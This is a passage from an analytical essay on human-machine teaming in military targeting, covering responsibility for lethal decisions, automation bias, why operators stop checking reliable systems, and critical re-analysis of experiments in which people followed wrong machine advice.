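The third ground for teaming, that it preserves human responsibility, can be set out as follows:

1. Somebody must be answerable for a decision to kill, and a machine cannot be.
2. In a human-machine team, a person approves each attack or can stop it.
3. A person who approves an attack, or could have stopped it, is answerable for it.
4. Therefore, a human-machine team always has somebody who is answerable.

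Governments find this argument attractive. Enemark notes that the British defence AI strategy of 2022 centres on human-machine teaming rather than machine autonomy, and that the accompanying policy calls human judgement over outcomes "essential". American officials often say that Defense Department policy will always keep a human in the loop. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), this has never been the policy. Alexander, however, reads the department's directive on autonomous weapons as currently keeping people in or on the loop. The directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", fits Providence's reading better because it does not require a person to approve each attack.

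The weakest step in the argument is the claim that whoever approves an attack is answerable for it. An operator might have 15 seconds to approve a target, see only the word "hostile" and a confidence score, and be unable to find out how the software produced either. The responsibility problem is that if the target turns out to be a civilian lorry, investigators can blame the operator for approving the attack, even though the operator had no way of knowing that the label was wrong.

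Enemark calls such a person a "predesignated scapegoat". Punishing them is unfair and leaves the real cause of the mistake undiscovered, so the mistake may happen again. He argues that human control is meaningful only if it covers the selection and engagement of targets, leaves time to intervene, does not involve excessive trust in the AI, makes it fair to blame the person, and is part of the system's design. The operator with 15 seconds fails several of these conditions. Enemark says that if the pace of events leaves people no choice but to trust the machine, that trust is "forced and therefore false".

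Filler replies that responsibility belongs with command. Under US Navy regulations, a captain is responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin, because she was supposed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Likewise, a commander who delegates part of an attack to software remains responsible for it. Filler therefore denies that AI creates a gap in responsibility and attributes any gap to institutions that let senior leaders plead ignorance while their juniors take the blame. He describes this as a "moral car wash", in which layers of computation and procedure make violence feel technically authorised instead of personally chosen.

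Sparrow and Henschke also expect the law to assign responsibility to someone further up the chain of command. That would be fairer than blaming the operator, but only if the commander could have known what the system was likely to do. A commander who received accurate error rates and still allowed 15 seconds for each target is clearly responsible, but less so if the manufacturer gave false assurances. Detailed logs would help investigators tell these cases apart, but Filler warns that a record of how a system reached its output is no substitute for a person who must answer for it.

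### Control set before launch

If responsibility belongs to the commander who decides how to use a weapon, the operator's approval may not be necessary. Wood (2026) defends this view for "off-the-loop" systems, which nobody can guide or stop once they are in use. He argues that people can control such a weapon by deciding beforehand such things as where it may operate and what it may attack. If the weapon stays within those limits, in his view, it carries out the commander's will and the commander is responsible for the result. Wood assumes that states try in good faith to follow the law.

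He compares this to a thermostat that its owner can adjust only in the morning. Suppose a colleague who becomes ill in the cold visits in the afternoon, and the owner has forgotten to raise the temperature. The owner has failed morally by setting the thermostat wrongly, even though it was under control.

Other writers also want to shift attention to earlier decisions. Deveraux (2026) argues that American policy should define appropriate human judgement throughout an engagement, rather than focus on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives" to keep people morally and legally responsible for autonomous weapons.

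Enemark's example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition, illustrates the main objection. The Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then crashes into it. It has a time limit and fixed geographical boundaries, but it is apparently not designed to call off the attack if people unexpectedly approach the radar. On Wood's view, the commander may still be responsible for their deaths, for launching the weapon where people might appear. But holding the commander responsible does not protect the people near the radar. Limits set before launch work best where little is likely to change before impact.

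Enemark accepts part of this. He would allow less strict human control over weapons that attack incoming missiles in places with few civilians, such as much of the sea and air. In cities, and for attacks on people, he would generally want stricter control, with a human deciding before anything fires. Varying control in this way is more convincing than applying a single rule to every weapon. It also matters for over-reliance, because with an off-the-loop weapon, at least nobody is misled into thinking that an operator is checking its targets.

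### Ignoring evidence and overriding it

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, an operator follows a wrong label without noticing the evidence against it. For example, the operator accepts the label "hostile" and never looks at the altitude reading that would show the aircraft is an airliner. In the strong form, the operator sees the altitude, realises that it does not fit an attack, and still accepts the label.

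Both forms of automation bias require that the operator could reasonably have used the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore do not apply the term when the workload is too heavy for anyone to check. They also do not apply it to Israeli analysts who reportedly approved AI-generated targets in Gaza within seconds, and they regard any resulting wrongful killings as misuse of the system. Their definition is narrower than the ordinary one, but it usefully directs blame towards whoever set the pace of work.

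Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the strong form with an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI help. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted AI advice that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Following the AI could have been reasonable if the experts lacked confidence in their first answers, as they might have. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that confidence does not determine whether trust is justified. A loan officer who knows that a scoring system handles irregular incomes badly should not defer to it about such an applicant, even if the officer feels unsure.

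The reply works for the loan officer, who has a specific reason to doubt the system, but less well for the pathologists, who may have had no way to tell good advice from bad. They may not have been over-relying by the standard of Guo and colleagues. But switching did more harm than good in this experiment, so the experts were not choosing well when to follow the AI.

Jovchevski and colleagues think deference may be rational when a system reliably does much better than people at something people cannot verify. When an operator does have contrary evidence, they consider weak automation bias a form of negligence, because the operator should have looked at the evidence and other people may suffer from the failure to do so. They object to the strong form for different reasons.

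One objection to teaming is that it can undermine the operator's autonomy. A radiologist who believes that a growth looks suspicious, but discharges the patient because the software classifies it as benign, is acting against their own judgement. An undecided radiologist who defers to the software is not, so any loss of autonomy has to be judged from their behaviour over time. Someone who keeps trusting a system after repeated errors may have stopped revising their beliefs in response to evidence. Organisations can encourage this by demanding lengthy justifications from anyone who disagrees with the software, until people no longer see themselves as entitled to decide.

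The other reason is that an operator has a duty to exercise moral judgement when lives are at stake. A person who orders a strike should be able to justify it with facts about the target, such as where it was and what it was doing. An operator who saw contrary evidence but deferred to the system can only say that it is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this inadequate, because the human was included to treat the machine's output as possibly wrong. They suggest that a death caused by such deference is morally worse than the same death caused by a weapon that officials had openly authorised to decide for itself.

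In military settings, the argument from duty is stronger than the one from autonomy, because the people under attack have much more to lose than an operator who loses autonomy. The comparison with autonomous weapons is harder to accept, though it is plausible if the operator contributes only the appearance of judgement. An operator who defers too often but still stops some wrongful attacks is better for the people on the ground than no operator.

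### What a human check is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on whether people check. Suppose software produces 1,000 target assessments and gets 10 per cent of them wrong, which is 100 errors. A person who checks an assessment catches 80 per cent of the errors. If people check every assessment, they catch 80 errors and 20 remain, or 2 per cent of the total. If they check one in ten, chosen at random, they see about ten errors and catch eight. The other 92 remain, so the error rate is 9.2 per cent. The formula is:

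remaining error rate = *e* × (1 − *c* × *k*)

Here *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of assessments that people check, and *k* is the share of errors they correct when they check.

Weak automation bias lowers *c* because people look at fewer cases, while strong automation bias lowers *k* because people leave errors they find uncorrected. If the checkers examined all 1,000 assessments but deferred to the software on half of the errors they found, they would correct only 40. The remaining error rate would be 6 per cent, three times as high as with proper checking.

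Suppose that people working without the software would get 5 per cent of assessments wrong. The team gets 2 per cent wrong if it checks every case, and 9.2 per cent wrong if it checks one in ten. It has to check at least 62.5 per cent of cases to do as well as people without the software. Real checkers could do better than this by concentrating on doubtful cases, or worse if a heavy workload made them careless. They would also reject some correct assessments by mistake.

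The arguments for teaming therefore depend on checking to different degrees:

| Argument | Does it depend on people checking the machine? |
|---|---|
| Teaming protects soldiers. | Mostly not. A pilot who stays on the ground is safe from enemy missiles whether or not anyone checks the drone's targets. Protection from friendly fire may depend on it. |
| Teaming reduces mistakes and civilian harm. | Yes, if the machine alone makes more or worse mistakes than people do, as in the example. No, if it is already better without them. |
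| Teaming keeps a responsible human in charge. | Yes, if the operator is the responsible person. If it is the commander who set the limits in advance, that commander must have checked the limits and the system's reliability. |
| A state that could spare lives with teaming ought to adopt it. | Only if the lives it expects to save depend on checking. |

A more accurate machine would weaken the practical case for checking its assessments, but not the moral one. If the software's error rate fell from 10 to 1 per cent, leaving nine in ten assessments unchecked would cause far fewer deaths. But nobody would have considered whether the attacks based on those assessments were justified, and people who think every decision to kill requires human judgement would still consider that wrong.

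## Why people stop checking reliable machines

When software is right 99 times in 100, an operator who checks every output finds nothing wrong in 99 of every 100 checks. Researchers have offered several explanations for why such an operator eventually stops checking. The operator's attention drifts to other work, they rely on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves, they feel that responsibility is shared, and their unused skills fade. When time is short, each check also uses a larger share of it. Most of the evidence comes from simulated flying, industrial plants and medicine, and little comes from armed forces.

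Some of this behaviour is sensible. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 analysis, which *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recounts, distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on a system for more than it can do, which leads to errors of both commission and omission. Disuse is neglecting a system that would help, usually out of distrust. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who supervise it. One crew can both misuse and disuse the same console, for instance by accepting every label on the screen while ignoring an alarm that has given false warnings before.

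### Attention, shortcuts and shared responsibility

People have limited attention, so it usually makes sense to shift it away from a machine that seldom fails. Kahn and colleagues report that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving software in 2016 and wrote that he had missed his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Attention also lapses when there is nothing else to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour while watching a display where little happened. She adds that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

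An operator can also look at the screen without checking the machine's answer. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, write that people tend to avoid mental effort and that a machine's answer gives them a way to do so. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that fluent text from a language model makes this worse, because a coherent recommendation gives people less reason to think of an alternative. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

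*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the founding laboratory experiment, which measured how often people missed events that a computer aid failed to report and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. In a simulated flying task, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had the aid, which announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always correct.

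Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others, so it was right on the remaining 88.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | There were none to follow |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
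| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better than those without it. They got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about six fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. According to the published paper's abstract, the students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

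A student who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88. The students caught between five and six of the aid's 12 failures but responded wrongly to five events that it had handled correctly, so their own judgement added less than one correct response in 100.

The unaided students scored almost perfectly on the six unannounced events partly because any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing the event. On the 88 ordinary events, they were right only 82 per cent of the time. The same scoring rule applied to both groups, so the comparison between them is still fair, but unaided people would probably miss more in a harder task.

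The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so too much faith in it does not explain these results. They guessed that it was about 81 per cent reliable in announcing events and 82 per cent reliable in its instructions, when the true figure for each was 94 per cent. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), although Skitka's commentary gives the opposite interpretation of this result. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors, with a stronger correlation of 0.66. But the students answered the questionnaire after the task, so some of them may have been excusing mistakes they suspected they had made.

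In a further experiment, Skitka found that pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. She had 48 students do the task alone and 48 pairs do it together, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. One possible reason for the result is social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group. In earlier research that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. But the second crew member in her experiment also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so distraction could explain the result just as well.

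If three reviewers in a military approval chain check a target independently and each catches 80 per cent of errors, 0.8 per cent of errors get through. If the second and third reviewers only confirm that the first has signed, 20 per cent get through, though the paperwork looks the same.

### Losing the skill to take over

Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants where operators supervise automatic controls. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks that are too difficult to automate. The operator's job is then to watch the system and occasionally take over in a crisis.

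Taking over from an automated system requires skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while novices make it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Automation removes the routine work that kept operators in practice, but they still occasionally have to take over, usually when something has gone wrong and control requires more skill than normal.

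Knowledge also depends on practice. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had acquired under manual control, which the next generation would never acquire. Staff officers who spent ten years writing plans by hand may spot a bad one from the software, because they have more to compare it with than officers who have only ever approved the software's plans.

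Operators also need to know what is happening when the machine fails. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over at once has no time to do this, and may not have seen the early signs of a fault because the machine compensated for it until it no longer could.

Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. She argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and considers more factors, nobody can verify those decisions in real time, and the operator can at best judge whether they seem acceptable. Her claim is too strong as a general rule, because a mistake is often easier to spot than to avoid. An officer who could not calculate the fastest route for a convoy can still see that the proposed one crosses a destroyed bridge. Her argument applies best when the operator has no evidence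 apart from the machine's output.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most operator training. Organisations have a strong incentive to train operators less, because a system that seldom fails seems to justify a smaller training budget. Her paper explains how skills could fade, but it offers few measurements and so does not show how quickly they do.

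### The reliability paradox

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies of people working with automated aids and reported that consistently accurate aids produce more automation-bias errors than aids of varying accuracy. Without occasional failures to remind them to check, users come to see checking as wasted effort, so the operators of a more reliable machine can be less careful.

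How much people check a system seems to depend on their experience of its errors as well as on how many it makes. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites earlier research in which users who encountered a system's mistakes during training checked it more afterwards. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first, but the second group underestimated what the system could do.

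*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up radiologists' confidence in an AI before giving them wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent, so expertise offered only partial protection. The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so these figures do not predict how radiologists would perform with a real product.

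Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias when people had only a single task, typically diagnosis, where the machine's answer was hard to verify. This challenged the view that the bias occurs only when people are juggling several tasks. Their review cannot show how common the problem is, because it included only studies in which errors had occurred, and few of those tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found no effect from task complexity or interruptions, contrary to its researchers' expectations.

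Romeo and Conti's review focuses on AI and covers 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants. They identify professional experience as the most important protection against over-reliance. They also describe research by Duan and colleagues suggesting that people carry trust from one AI system to the next, which they seldom do with human colleagues. A soldier who has used excellent navigation software might therefore trust an unrelated targeting tool too readily.

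Three of the 35 studies found no general tendency to defer to machines. In one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to decide which teachers' contracts to end. Participants were more likely to follow the algorithm when its advice matched an ethnic stereotype. Some apparent deference may therefore be people accepting advice that confirms what they already believed, and more scepticism about software would not correct that.

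### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule helps separate sensible reliance from carelessness. Checking pays when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss that a check would prevent, exceeds the cost of checking:

*e* × *k* × *L* > *C*

Here *e* is the machine's error rate, *k* is the share of errors that a check corrects, *L* is the loss from an uncorrected error, and *C* is the cost of one check.

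Suppose software flags enemy vehicles in drone footage, and each wrong flag sends a patrol on a wasted 100-minute trip. An analyst needs three minutes to check a flag and catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Checking a wrong flag therefore saves 80 minutes on average, so checking saves more time than it takes if more than 3.75 per cent of flags are wrong (3 ÷ 80). The table shows what happens to 1,000 flags if the analyst checks them only when the error rate is above that level.

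| Share of flags that are wrong | Expected saving from one check | Does checking pay? | Wrong flags caught | Wrong flags left | Total minutes lost, including checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 minutes | Yes | 80 of 100 | 20 | 5,000 |
| 3% | 2.4 minutes | No | 0 of 30 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | No | 0 of 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

When the machine's error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent, the analyst goes from catching most mistakes to catching none, but half as many mistakes get through. A unit that judged the analyst by the share of errors caught would conclude that the analyst was failing, although its patrols would be making fewer wasted trips.

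The software with a 3 per cent error rate is much more accurate than the first version, but more wrong flags get through, 30 instead of 20, because checking is no longer worth the time it takes. The unit still gains overall because it saves 3,000 minutes of checking. But if each wrong flag harmed a civilian and wasted nobody's time, the unit would still save those minutes while civilians suffered 50 per cent more mistakes. Total harm may fall as machines improve, but a particular improvement can still increase it.

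Aids usually help on balance. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note in *Automation bias* that most research on clinical decision support finds better overall performance, though it often overlooks the new errors the aids introduce. The benefit depends on the task. In the experiment reported in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a highly reliable aid made people more accurate on difficult tasks but not on easy ones, and a less reliable aid was no better than none.

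Reliance is justified when the drawbacks of a check would outweigh its benefits, given the machine's accuracy in the conditions at hand and the harm to everyone affected. Kahn (2025) gives a military example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot is told to keep hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the right angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. A pilot who follows this instruction is therefore not over-relying on the computer.

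Over-reliance means skipping a check that would have paid. Operators can do this by using the wrong value for any part of the rule.

Analysts may undervalue the harm a mistake would cause, because they do the work of checking and face the complaints about delay, while somebody else suffers the harm. Suppose a wrong flag leads to a strike on a family's car, and a commander would give up 100,000 minutes of staff time to prevent that. A three-minute check would be worthwhile if the software was wrong more than about once in 27,000 flags. By this reasoning, checking before a lethal decision is almost always worthwhile when there is time.

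They may also apply an average error rate to an unusual case. Suppose the software with a 3 per cent error rate is wrong in 21 of 100 flags from a foggy valley, but in only nine of the other 900. Checking all 1,000 flags would take more time than it saved, but checking the 100 from the valley would take 300 minutes, catch about 17 of the 30 wrong flags and save about 1,680 minutes. An analyst who ignored the fog because the software was 97 per cent accurate overall would be over-relying on it.

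Operators may not know the error rate. If software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, an operator who handles 50 outputs has about a 60 per cent chance of encountering no errors. Operators who do not check are unlikely to notice if the rate rises, for example because the enemy has learned to deceive the software. Checking a sample of outputs to monitor the error rate can therefore be worthwhile, even when checking a single output would not justify the effort.

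Skill loss also raises the error rate at which checking is worthwhile. If the analyst is out of practice and catches only 40 per cent of wrong flags, that threshold is 7.5 per cent, twice the earlier one, so software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time is no longer worth checking. The analyst then checks less and gets less practice, which makes the next check even less useful. Each decision to skip a check may be reasonable for the analyst even when the arrangement as a whole is a management failure of the kind Parasuraman and Riley called abuse.

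### Checking under time pressure

In combat, the main drawback of a check may be the danger of waiting. High stakes then no longer guarantee that checking is worthwhile, because they make both delays and errors more harmful. Suppose an air-defence crew considers it equally bad to shoot down a friendly aircraft and to let an attacker through, and a check corrects 80 per cent of the software's wrong labels. If the delay adds one percentage point to the chance that an attacker gets through, checking is worthwhile when more than 1.25 per cent of labels are wrong. If it adds five points, the threshold is 6.25 per cent. A crew whose software is wrong 3 per cent of the time should check in the first case and fire without checking in the second, even if it trusts the software equally in both.

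The time a crew has to check a machine's output depends partly on the enemy and partly on the crew's own commanders, who decide how many tracks each operator handles and how many analysts work a shift. An operator with only ten seconds may be right not to check, even if commanders were wrong to leave so little time.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti summarise, Cao and colleagues found that people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide, and trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to study the problem first. But on spatial reasoning tasks, they resisted the suggestions even when rushed. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

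For military teams, the theory leads to several predictions:

- Crews will check less as the pace rises, even if they think no better of the machine.
- They will be most likely to miss a failure that follows a long run of correct outputs. An enemy therefore gains most by deceiving a system whose operators have good reason to trust it.
- The longer a crew has only supervised, the worse it will perform when it has to take over.
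- Extra approvers will catch few additional errors unless each of them examines the evidence independently.
- Checking will survive high reliability best where a glance at independent evidence is enough, as with a gauge beside an alarm.

This evidence does not show how large the effects will be in a particular unit, but it suggests a limit on what human supervision can achieve. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds. She argued that a plant should not be built if engineers could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

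## Experiments on wrong machine advice in targeting tasks

Several recent experiments test over-reliance with simplified targeting tasks. People decide whether an aircraft or a building is hostile, receive machine advice that may be wrong, and can then change their answer. Most of these experiments are short games, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers count mistakes.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

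Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds.

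In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its identification was correct. This produced eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

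Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it contradicted them about half the time, however skilled they were. Assuming they rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed their answer in almost 46 per cent of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that the rate at which people switched after AI advice varied with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know slightly more than nothing about a subject become overconfident. In the raw data, respondents with close to average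 scores switched most often. The estimate for people with the most background is less certain because few people scored highly, and only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

A bigger problem is that the curve counts every switch, including those that corrected a mistake, so a group that switches more often may be over-relying on the adviser or making better use of it. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that improved the answer rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased, which suggests that people with more background chose better.

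Participants also did little better than chance, getting 53 per cent of the practice rounds right when guessing would have got 50. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Accordingly, participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. The best performers switched more often for a tested AI (about 20 per cent of the time) than for one still in testing (16 per cent), while the weakest performers treated both alike.

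### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to make the decision feel more serious. They showed participants pictures of children and of the destruction caused by a drone strike, and told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they had answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right. The robot told them that it could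 make mistakes. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with them half the time.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
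| First identifications that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identifications that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online adults' final answers were less accurate than chance. This was possible because the robot contradicted people at random, so when it disagreed with them, it was right only if their first answer was wrong. If first answers were as accurate in these trials as in the others, the robot was right in about 28 per cent of its disagreements with students and 35 per cent of those with online adults. Participants rarely changed an answer that the robot had confirmed, so the loss of accuracy over all 12 trials was about half as large as after a disagreement, around 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online adults.

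Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to trust unreliable AI. They suggest that people might have been expected to notice that the robot disagreed with them half the time and conclude that it was faulty, but six disagreements in 12 trials are weak evidence of a fault. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would contradict a typical student about four times, and would do so six or more times in roughly one session in six. Participants were unsure of their own answers, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100, and the online adults rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to the robot made sense given that belief, but they were wrong to hold it without evidence of the robot's accuracy.

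Participants who kept their answer after the machine disagreed had been more confident in it, at about 66 out of 100, than those who gave way, at about 50. Participants were also less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests that machine advice may be less likely to talk people into an attack than out of one. Making the robot more humanlike made little difference. Participants changed their identifications in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that gave its opinion in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent with a talking humanoid.

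The reversal rates do not predict what trained analysts would do. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they chose its difficulty so that participants would feel uncertain. The experiment shows how people behave when they can no longer see the evidence and have only a memory they doubt to weigh against the machine's answer. An analyst who can replay the drone footage is in a much better position, unless the pace of work leaves no time to replay it.

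### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets training to become army officers at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers had reasons to expect either the cadets or the public to do worse. Officers under pressure to act quickly might rely too much on machines. But cadets study military technology and AI, and expect to use such systems in combat. They were also more sceptical of AI. More cadets disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people, while the public tended to agree.

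The researchers counted mistakes only when the advice came from the AI, and only in the five easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong identification in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. The adjusted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the cadets made only 20 such mistakes.

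Cadets responded more to what they were told about an adviser's testing than to whether it was human. Across all rounds, they switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it had not. The rates for AI and human advisers were almost the same, at 6.5 and 6.1 per cent. Neither distinction made a significant difference to the public. (The study's descriptive tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, but the cadets switch much less than the public in both.)

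Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets knew, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was just as likely to be wrong as the other one, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. Paying attention to test results protects soldiers only if the results are honest and the tests resemble the conditions they fight in. If a manufacturer exaggerates its product's reliability, soldiers who pay attention to such claims could be misled more than those who ignore them.

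### What the error rates leave out

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures appear to include rounds in which the advice was correct, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. Each person completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI. That implies about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice for the public and 524 for the cadets, whether the advice was right or wrong. The study's totals are close, at 1,592 and 516. If half the advice was wrong, the error rates double to about 8 and 18 per cent, which matches the statistical model.

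Even these rates understate the effect of wrong advice, because they include cases where the person's first answer was already wrong and the advice could not mislead them. During practice, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. If each group was as accurate in the easier rounds, wrong advice misled cadets in about 10 per cent of the cases where their first answer was right, and the public in about 35 per cent. The gap between the groups would then be wider than in the published figures.

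The rates for algorithm aversion need a larger correction. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias, and that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to follow correct advice. But they count any failure to switch after correct advice as aversion, even though people whose first answer was already right had no reason to switch.

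This must have happened often with the cadets. About 258 of their rounds should have had correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 of these as aversion. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in 89 per cent of these rounds. That is hard to believe, since they got 77 per cent right during practice. An example screen in the study's appendix also shows an adviser confirming a participant's first answer, so such rounds did occur.

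The table estimates how many real rejections remain, using the practice scores and assuming that half of the advice was wrong.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Total rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice and a right first answer | about 35% | about 10% |
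| Did not switch after correct advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, and first answer was wrong | about 304 | about 30 |
| As a share of all rounds | about 19% | about 6% |

These estimates are rough because the practice rounds were easier in some ways, with no time limit and the whole aircraft shown, but participants were still learning. If the public got 65 per cent of first answers right instead of 52, their real rejections would fall to about 200, still more than the 143 times they followed wrong advice. Cadets' real rejections would number about 48 if they got 70 per cent right and about 10 if they got 85 per cent right, so it is unclear whether they more often rejected good advice or accepted bad advice. The equal rates of aversion in the two groups are probably an artefact of the counting. Cadets seem to have rejected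 good advice less often than the public, as Kahn and colleagues originally predicted.

The researchers could settle this by recalculating the rates separately for rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. They acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish participants' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answers.

### Whether training explains the difference

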